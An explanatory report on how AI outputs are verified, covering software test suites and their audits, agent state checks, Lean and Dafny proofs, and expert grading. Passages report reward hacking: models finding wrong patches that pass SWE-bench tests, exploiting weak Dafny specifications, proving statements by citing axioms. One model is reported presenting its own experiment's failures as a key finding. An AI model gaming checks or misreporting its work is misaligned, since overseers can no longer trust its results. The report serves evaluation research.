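The developer first prepares a container, an isolated copy of a computer system with the necessary software, so that faulty code does no damage outside it and every attempt starts from the same state. A program copies the model's code into the container and runs the tests. Each test gives the code an input and compares the result with an expected one. A bug fix usually has to pass some tests that failed before the fix, and some that already passed, to check whether the fix broke something else.

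Many agents do work that produces no code to run, such as booking a meeting or filling in a spreadsheet. For these tasks, a script checks the final state of the files, databases and application settings.

### What a passed test shows

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and it writes this:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function returns "true" whenever the year is divisible by 4. It passes three tests, which expect "false" for 2023 and "true" for 2024 and 2000. The function is still wrong, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It would incorrectly return "true" for 1900 and 2100. The test for 2000 doesn't catch this error because 2000 is divisible by 400, so the correct rule also gives "true".

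The function is wrong for three years in every 400, or 0.75%. If a program is wrong on a share *e* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* tests on randomly chosen inputs is (1 − *e*)^*n*. This function would pass three random tests 98% of the time and a hundred 47% of the time. A tester would need to try 398 random years for a 95% chance of catching the error, but testing 1900 would always catch it.

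Passing the three tests is therefore evidence about untested cases only if the program handles them the same way as the tested ones, and the tests cannot show that it does.

The early benchmarks had too few tests. Gupta and Joshi recount that in 2023 researchers gave the HumanEval benchmark 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19.3 to 28.9%. Adding tests can also introduce mistakes. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones were actually wrong.

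### Wrong patches that pass

The most closely studied tests are those of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source projects. The model receives a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The tests come from the developers' solution, called the reference patch.

OpenAI chose the 500 tasks from 1,699 with the help of 93 annotators, who flagged 61.1% for unfair tests, according to *RoboBugBench* (2026). They looked for tests that reject valid patches but did not measure how often tests accept wrong ones. The research group Epoch AI was once confident that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

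Later audits found many more problems. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), some tests never run part of the changed code, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), a model wrote new tests to distinguish each accepted patch from the reference patch, and these tests rejected 26.8% of them.

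Both figures rely on the reference patch as the standard of correctness, so valid solutions that behave differently can be marked wrong. Before the count, *SWE-ABS* found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and it revised or removed those tests.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks accept a wrong patch when a model deliberately looks for one. The study sampled 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and counted a task if some patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference patch. Different behaviour is not always a mistake, so the last column counts only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

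| Model looking for wrong patches | Tasks that accept one, any input | Tasks that accept one, input in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference patch | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the paper put the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 at 28.6%, and the survey by Gupta and Joshi still gives 28.5%. Rajan corrected it after finding that on three of the 14 tasks he had counted, every patch that passed was the correct fix. The sample is small and covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects, but the table shows that the rate depends heavily on the model used.

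These rates measure what the tests permit, and models that are simply trying to solve a task submit wrong patches less often. Rajan checked 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. He calls this a lower bound because a patch counted only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model reviews agreed that it was wrong. TestJack, another audit he cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. It used different models and a different rule for confirming errors, so the true share could lie almost anywhere between 0.9% and 43.5%.

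### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also require behavior that the instructions don't mention. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents were told to use an application's folder name if its proper name was unreadable. Two agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removed the ".app" ending, which the instruction didn't mention.

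OpenAI explains that developers write such tests to validate a specific change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. Rajan reports that in an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had picked those tasks because models solved them inconsistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

Dan and colleagues overhauled SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, and repaired or discarded 480 of them.

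| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading setup decided the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| Tests required something the instruction did not state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests missed part of the change or checked incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gave away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

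The best system solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. Dan and colleagues also tracked 27 tasks whose instructions had been corrected. Every agent they tried had failed 18 of these before the correction, so at least some apparent limits of the models were faults in the tasks.

The overhaul did much less to reduce wrong acceptances, because the engineers wrote almost no new tests. When Rajan sampled 100 of the remaining tasks, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

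A good test suite can also become unreliable after its release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work on the command line, needed repair within months, although people and models had reviewed them carefully. In 12 of the 28, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website. In eight, the memory, disk space or time was too tight for the task to run reliably. The repairs moved one agent up three places in the ranking.

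### Repairing a test suite

Language models can easily write new tests, but many of those tests are defective. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to reject the wrong patches he had found. Of the 105 that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a correct fix. Some called code that did not exist at the given location, and others checked for the opposite of what the documentation described.

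Running each new test on the reference patch exposes these defects, but it does not show that the test catches the wrong patch. Rajan at first used a language model to judge this, and on that basis the paper's first version reported that he had repaired 9 of 11 faulty tasks for $3.60 in model calls. When he later ran the tests, they confirmed only 2 repairs among the 8 tasks that were actually faulty.

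Part of the shortfall came from a file mix-up that gave most of the new tests the wrong targets. But an earlier run without the mix-up, which cost $5.57, did no better. In that earlier run, the model judged 7 of the 8 tasks repaired and execution confirmed one, although the run also lacked the check on the reference patch.

Rajan's revised method keeps a test only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it. It produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public set of training data. The $3.60 price was misleading because it left out the step that determines whether a repair works, though that step is cheap.

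Having people repair tasks costs far more. In the overhaul of SWE-Bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that automated audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that is $40,400. As part of this work, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve each task from the corrected instruction alone.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

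A patch that passes good tests may still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate in the automatic tests. The projects would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

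Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The gap is therefore closer to a measure of end-to-end correctness, since a project has to maintain the code it accepts, and is not an error rate for the tests.

METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise the patch after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

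### Checking the state an agent leaves behind

For agents that use ordinary desktop software, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built state checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 applications. A coding agent wrote the checks for each application in three steps:

1. It listed what a script could inspect, such as bookmarks, cell contents or preferences, and the most reliable way to read each. For a browser this might be its debugging interface, and for a document the saved file.
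2. It wrote small commands that read these values and compare them with expected ones.
3. It tested the commands on the real application, with examples that should pass and examples that should fail, and fixed them until they worked reliably.

Wei and colleagues then looked for remaining errors by having a strong agent carry out 450 simple tasks. A language model judged each result from the record of the run, the scripts checked it independently, and the two disagreed on 159 tasks. The scripts were wrong in 76 of these, and an automatic repair procedure fixed 68. Agreement with human reviewers rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. Comparing the two judgments cannot reveal an error that the script and the model share, because only disagreements are investigated.

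The final scripts' results matched human grades on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model that judged from screenshots. Many mistakes are nearly invisible on a screen, such as when an agent types two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. A script can detect this error by reading the contents of the cells.

However, Wei and colleagues had left out 17 tasks that a script could not fully check, so the comparison covers only tasks that a script can. In a diagram, for instance, a script can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to check whether it connects the right two boxes.

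*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that checking programs can pass work that contains a serious error. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, had coding models write 603 checking programs, all of which gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 office tasks, they then changed the most important number in the finished document, the kind of error that would make it useless to a client. None of the 38 checking programs failed the altered document. 25 still gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by between 0.4 and 10.7%.

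Those 13 programs detected the error, but averaging it with the other checks reduced its effect on the score. An OpenComputer task has about seven checks, and its score is the share that pass, so an agent that fails only the most important one still scores about 86%. Shi and colleagues recommend failing any output that gets an essential fact wrong and using the average only for partial credit. They also recommend testing each check on correct documents with planted errors before anyone relies on it.

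State checks can be too strict as well. In one calendar task from another benchmark, an agent that schedules the meeting correctly but in a slightly different way gets zero, the same score as an agent that does nothing.

### What tests and environments cost

Most of the cost is in setup. A training environment is the software in which a model acts, such as a code project or a copy of a website. Each task adds an instruction and a check. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments.

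| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its check | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The website figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies to develop its ChatGPT agent. One copy can serve hundreds of tasks. If a $20,000 copy is used for 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each task.

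A $1,000 task can cost less than the model's attempts at it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model attempts a task 64 times in each of five training runs, and that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. The 320 attempts would then cost $7.50 each, or $2,400 in total, and a $1,000 task would add about $3 to the cost of each attempt.

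Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay more per task, because a poor task wastes expensive computation. They run a company that sells such tasks, and the estimate depends on a forecast. With the 100,000 tokens per attempt they reported at the time, the total falls to $480. But the reasoning holds whenever attempts cost more than the check, and especially for a task whose tests reject every correct solution, because every attempt at it is wasted.

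Once a check is set up, running it uses only computer time, with no expert or model call, and usually gives a verdict within seconds or minutes. Limiting memory or time too tightly to save computing resources can make correct code fail. Rejecting a correct output wastes an attempt, while accepting a faulty one puts the fault into use or, in training, rewards the model for it.

### When the original program is the test

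Most of the errors in this section arise because someone has to write down the expected results in advance. Rebuilding an existing program largely avoids this problem. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (404 Media, 2026) reported that hobbyists were using AI to recover the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, work that used to take volunteer teams years. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) explained that the work suits AI agents because they can check the result automatically against the original.

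The original game is a nearly complete test of the agent's code. If the agent compiles its version of a function and gets exactly the same machine code as in the game, the two behave identically on every input. If the machine code differs, the agent can still run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The original supplies the expected result for any input, but someone still has to choose the inputs.

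This works because the aim is to copy the original program, so even its bugs count as correct. The shop owner whose customers paid twice has no correct program to compare against, so her agent's fix can be tested only against the cases someone thought to write down.

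## Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, not only those someone chose to test. People usually check proofs by reading them, which is slow, and they sometimes miss mistakes. A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof once someone has written the statement and the proof in a formal language. Most AI work of this kind uses the proof assistant Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

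This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the formal statement that, given any two propositions *p* and *q* and a proof *h* that both are true, "*q* and *p*" is true. The second line is the proof, which extracts the proofs of *q* and *p* from *h* and joins them in that order.

Lean turns this text into a proof object, an expression that contains every inference in full. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, then checks that each inference follows one of a few fixed rules and that the conclusion is exactly the formal statement. If the author had joined the two proofs in the old order, Lean would reject the theorem, because a proof of *p* would be in the place where a proof of *q* is required.

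People rarely write long proofs at this level of detail. They use tactics, which are commands that search for a piece of the proof and fill it in. The kernel checks whatever the tactics produce, so a mistake in a tactic, or by the AI model that chooses the tactics, wastes time but does not make a false theorem pass.

Because a proof checker's false positive rate is close to zero, an attempt that passes is almost certainly a real proof, even if many others failed. This makes brute force worthwhile even on hard tasks. Goedel-Prover, an AI prover from 2025, made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems, according to Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

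Lean's rate of accepting false proofs is not exactly zero, because Lean is software and has had bugs. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions a recent bug that affected the kernel's soundness, its ability to reject every false proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes another, which let a tactic report success although the theorem had never gone through the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this second bug.

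A prover can also cheat without exploiting a bug. If a file declares a statement as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, the prover can "prove" the statement by citing the axiom. A tool called comparator prevents this by allowing only a short list of axioms. To guard against kernel bugs, other programmers can write their own checkers and run the same proof object through them. In *Lean*, de Moura invites people to submit such checkers to a public comparison.

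### Proving that a program is correct

The same idea works for software. In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, the programmer writes the specification next to the code. This is the faulty leap-year function from the discussion of tests, now with a specification:

```
method IsLeap(year: int) returns (leap: bool)
  ensures leap == (year % 4 == 0 &&
                   (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0))
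{
  leap := year % 4 == 0;
}
```

The "ensures" lines state what must be true of the result. Dafny turns the code and the specification into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets the specification for every year. The proof fails here, so Dafny rejects the function without anyone having to think of testing 1900.

Dafny's solver automates much of the proof that a Lean author would write by hand or with tactics, although harder programs still need hints from the programmer. Tan describes a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express. Dafny users also have to trust more software, because they rely on the solver and the translation into formulas rather than on a small kernel.

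In this example, the specification is as long as the code and just as easy to get wrong. If the programmer had required only that the function return "true" for years divisible by 400, Dafny would accept a function that returns "true" for every year, and the proof would be valid.

Tan trained open models to write Dafny programs for tasks adapted from a collection of programming problems, rewarding them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. When he examined the programs, he found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems, so the increase did not establish that they had become better at writing verified code.

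He then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model revise its programs using the verifier's messages. The pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This is better evidence of real improvement, though its strength depends on how many weak specifications remained. The two increases can't be compared directly, because both the tasks and the training changed.

### When the formal statement is the wrong one

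An accepted proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms and the assumptions written into the statement. The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended.

Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A beginner might write it in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

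A formula copied exactly from a textbook can mean something different in Lean, because Lean's functions must return a value for every input. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. Dividing 2 by 0 also gives 0, as does taking the real square root of −1.

A false statement like Buzzard's does limited harm, because nobody can prove it. The more dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy:

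- **Contradictory assumptions.** Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can prove the statement without doing any of the intended mathematics. One problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned the smallest period of a sequence. The formal version required that no smaller number be a period, but 0 always counts as one, so no sequence could meet the requirement.
- **A weaker claim.** Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

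*Beyond LLM Judge* describes a simple test for contradictory assumptions. A program replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. A statement that had already passed another check prompted this test. In that check, the formal version is translated back into ordinary language and compared with the original.

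### Faults in five Lean benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such mistakes in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings in about 10,300 problems, but most are only warnings, for example that a formula divides by something that might be zero. A single fault can also appear several times in the count, because the researchers examined 13 versions of the five sets, including seven versions of one.

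For 398 findings, the checkers proved that something was wrong. Half of these (199) came from unproved axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench, and another 79 were concrete counterexamples. The audit is therefore good evidence that faults are common enough to matter, but it does not give an overall error rate.

Faults in a benchmark's problems can raise or lower an AI prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems that were impossible to prove. After the problems were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the provers' scores.

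Automatic tools find only some unfaithful statements. *ProofPatch* (2026) looked for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions in statements that people had already labelled. It flagged 47 statements, two of them wrongly, but found only 5 to 8% of the unfaithful ones. Most of the unfaithful statements it missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which only a comparison with the original text can reveal.

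Language models can make that comparison, but they have the opposite weakness of raising many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. All 552 judgments cost $6.86. At that price, a model is useful for deciding what an expert should read first, and newer models may well be more accurate.

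OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard reports that 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knows only that the paper "comes with Lean" could easily think it did.

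Reading the statement can also be a large job. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom's AI system proved a version whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. A wrong one would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

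### A valid proof of a wrong answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an unfaithful statement leads to a wrong verdict in practice. Its method, mentioned earlier, uses Lean to check the majority answer during training. AI tools translate the problem and the majority answer into a Lean statement and check that the translation is consistent with the original. An AI prover then searches for a proof, and the attempts that gave the majority answer are rewarded only if Lean accepts a proof.

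The researchers then compared the verdicts with the true answers. Only 84.5% of the answers with a proof that Lean accepted were correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the errors to steps before the proof, such as translation, not to the prover's logic.

The method also missed 12% of the correct answers. A failed search does not show that an answer is wrong, since the translation may be faulty or the proof too hard to find.

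A language model that judged the answers directly accepted more of the correct ones (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. By these figures, the Lean method accepted roughly half as many wrong answers as the judge. Matching against a reference answer is more precise than either, but the Lean method is meant for problems without one.

### What formal proofs cost

Until recently, the main expense was expert labour. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, had taken about 20 person-years, including roughly nine on general tools and libraries. Thomas Hales also expected a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges, to take about 20 person-years. The project ran from 2003 to 2014.

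AI has greatly reduced this cost for mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. The proof has 13 million lines, and the agents generated about six billion output tokens. Anthropic gives no price, but at an illustrative $15 per million tokens, the output alone would cost about $90,000.

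Smaller projects need far less. In another Anthropic experiment, agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise the theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) provides a basic set of prompts for formalising papers of up to 150 pages that rely only on results already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. At the beginning of 2026, the three mathematicians had needed specialised workflows for their own papers. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger project in which thousands of agents formalise whole textbooks.

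All these projects started from proofs that people had already found. Finding a new proof can cost much more, and the cost is hard to predict because the search may fail.

Once a formal proof exists, an ordinary computer can check a typical file, with no expert and no model call. Checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was an extreme case. Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, so he needed a computer with 96 processor cores. Even that check took only computer time, whereas expert readers spent months on Andrew Wiles's original proof and found a serious gap in the first version.

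The effort needed for the specification has fallen less, because someone still has to decide whether it is right. That effort depends on the definitions and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line, and comparator confirmed that it matched the version already in Mathlib. By contrast, Tan recounts that a team of experts once spent a month translating just the statement of one advanced theorem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalisations, warns that people still need to verify whether the statements are faithful.

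For software, writing the specification is often the harder part, even when the definitions are simple. The owner of the online shop could ask for a proof that no order is charged twice. She would still have to define when two clicks belong to the same order, and what should happen if the payment service charges the card but its reply gets lost. The proof would not cover any case her definitions left out.

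### The lattice results of November 2026

The practical importance of a theorem may be unclear even when the theorem is correct and expresses what its authors meant. Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography is an example. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some lattice problems seem to be too hard even for future quantum computers. Two US cryptography standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on this difficulty.

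On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers of results found by an AI model, along with Lean proofs. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for the type of problem that post-quantum cryptography standards rely on. According to Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), some news coverage described it as cracking advanced encryption. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind the standards. Number 10's post also says that the formal proofs do not necessarily match every claim in the papers.

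A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had received the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the theorem does not break the standards. The algorithm's running time grows roughly as

*n*^(*c* × log *n*),

where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice and *c* depends on the number of components. This is far slower growth than cryptographers had expected, so the result is important in theory. If *c* were 1, and the logarithm had base 2, an attack on the standards' components of size 256 would take 256^8, or 2^64, steps. That would be alarming. But *c* is much larger, and the panel estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the weakest versions. The best attacks known before cost much less, and they too are far out of reach.

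The standards also become more secure by adding components, each of which stays at size 256. The speed-up applies mainly when that size grows, so it is little evidence of how the standards behave at higher security levels. The panel had to work out all of this separately, partly with the help of AI models, because the theorem describes how the amount of computation grows, not how much is needed for a particular system.

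The panel expects the attack to improve soon but recommended continuing the move to these standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems they replace. It also noted that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which came with a Lean-checked proof, had led to slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices.

On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US agency responsible for the standards, announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in them. That was 17 days after the cryptographers first received the work.

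## Expert review and real-world tests

Lean could check the proof of Anthropic's lattice theorem, but cryptographers had to work out what the theorem meant for systems in use. Experts do this kind of work wherever a specification leaves out something that matters. Sometimes even experts can't tell whether an output is correct by studying it. A new protein or a weather forecast may look right to all of them and still be wrong, so someone has to run an experiment or wait for the outcome.

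### What an expert notices

*DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. A tax break on up to $250,000 of gains requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet this requirement, but it never mentioned that she would lose the break around the end of August 2027.

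A program that compares the answer with the reference "both dates qualify" would accept it. A good tax adviser would not send it, because she knows three things that the question doesn't mention: Anna wants to keep the tax break whatever the date, sales often fall through, and clients expect a warning about deadlines they didn't think to ask about.

Experts are paid largely for knowing what to look for. Once an expert has noticed the omission, she can add it to a rubric, a list of criteria, and a lower-paid reviewer can check for it in the next case.

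Expert review gets harder as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models overlook files or produce unusable results, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from combining several sources. An expert sees an empty file at once but may have to reread everything to find a missing detail, so the cost per check can rise even as the number of errors falls.

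### How graders reach a verdict

Experts disagree with each other, so a careful evaluation starts with written instructions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines success for agents that use a web browser by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, but buying a warranty the user didn't ask for is not. A separate score covers how well the agent worked, so an agent stopped by a login page can fail the task but still get credit for its work.

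Instructions can't prevent every disagreement between graders. For example, if a user asks where NeurIPS 2025 is, graders may differ on whether a complete answer must mention the secondary venue in Mexico City.

At least two people should then grade each output without seeing each other's verdicts and, if possible, without knowing who produced it. A third person can settle disagreements. Evaluators should keep the original verdicts, because the agreement between them is the main evidence of how reliable the grading is.

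Rosset and colleagues report that the human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time in AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 agent runs with expert labels. Agreement can be much lower when people judge whether work is good enough. For example, METR found that maintainers rejected patches that their own projects had already accepted.

Raw agreement also depends on how often graders say yes. If two graders each pass 5% of runs at random, they agree on 90.5% of them without looking at any. Cohen's κ, a common measure, corrects for this:

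κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both graders pass 30% of runs, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 89.3% gives a κ of about 0.75. If both pass only 5%, chance agreement rises to 90.5%, and an observed agreement of 89.3% is slightly worse than chance.

Disagreement limits how accurately anyone can measure a verifier, because the expert labels are the standard of comparison. Suppose each grader is wrong on the same share *e* of runs, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

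(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.893,

which gives an *e* of about 5.7%. A perfect verifier would then match one grader's labels only 94.3% of the time. A verifier that repeated the grader's mistakes could score higher than the perfect one.

The distortion is worst on hard tasks. If only 20 of 1,000 outputs are correct, a grader with this error rate passes about 19 of them and wrongly passes 56 of the other 980. A perfect verifier would reject those 56, so measured against the grader's labels, it would seem to reject three quarters of the correct outputs.

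More graders help, at a price. The table keeps the assumption of independent errors and uses an illustrative $60 per grading.

| Procedure | Gradings per output | Wrong verdicts | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1 | 5.7% | $60 |
| Two graders, and a third if they disagree | 2.11 | 0.9% | $126 |
| Three graders every time | 3 | 0.9% | $180 |

The last two procedures always give the same result, because a third opinion can't change the outcome when the first two agree. Graders' errors are less independent than this in practice. If none of the graders knows about Anna's deadline, adding a fourth won't help.

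Setup means choosing tasks, writing instructions and finding qualified people. In the job advertisement *Researcher, Evaluations*, Epoch AI offers $115,000 to $200,000 a year for someone to build office tasks, write rubrics and run the evaluations, or about $64 to $111 an hour for a working year of 1,800 hours. Checking an output closely can take about two hours, as in the overhaul of SWE-Bench Pro, and would cost $128 to $222 at these salaries. The research organisation RAND says the high cost and slow speed of expert grading limit the evaluation of language models at scale.

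### Epoch's tests on its own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports the results of tests of six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, Hong's employer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the design of the previous round, a month earlier, in *The Epoch Brief*. That round had 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help.

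Epoch grades the results by hand, using the criteria it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

None of the six models reached that standard on any task in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's own index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

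Hand grading also showed what kinds of mistakes the models made. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A script that checked only whether the experiment had run and the report contained a finding would have passed this work. In another task, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

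In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they may be unreliable replacements for human graders.

A score of 65% can overstate how much of the job is done. Hong and colleagues point out that models may earn points on the easier criteria, and that a person still has to find and fix every mistake. They also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and dropping solved tasks keeps the average low and hides some progress. All the tasks come from one organisation, and there are so few that a single result can move an average by several points.

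The Remote Labor Index applies a similar test to freelance projects such as architecture and video. Human evaluators compare every result with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%.

Scale AI analysed hundreds of the early failures and found that 45.6% had quality problems that a client wouldn't accept. Another 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files, such as empty folders. A simple script could have caught many of those before an evaluator saw them.

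Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the index and two similar benchmarks use well-defined, fairly self-contained tasks. High scores would therefore not show that AI can do a whole profession's work end-to-end. For example, professionals often have to find out what a client wants before they can define the task.

### What it takes to check a scientific paper

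For a scientific paper, the expert also has to reconstruct the argument. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, breaks the work of checking one into six parts:

- identifying the central claims;
- finding the evidence for each claim;
- recovering the assumptions, including those the authors left out;
- checking that the evidence really supports the claims;
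- judging whether the methods suit the question;
- keeping track of limitations and contradictions.

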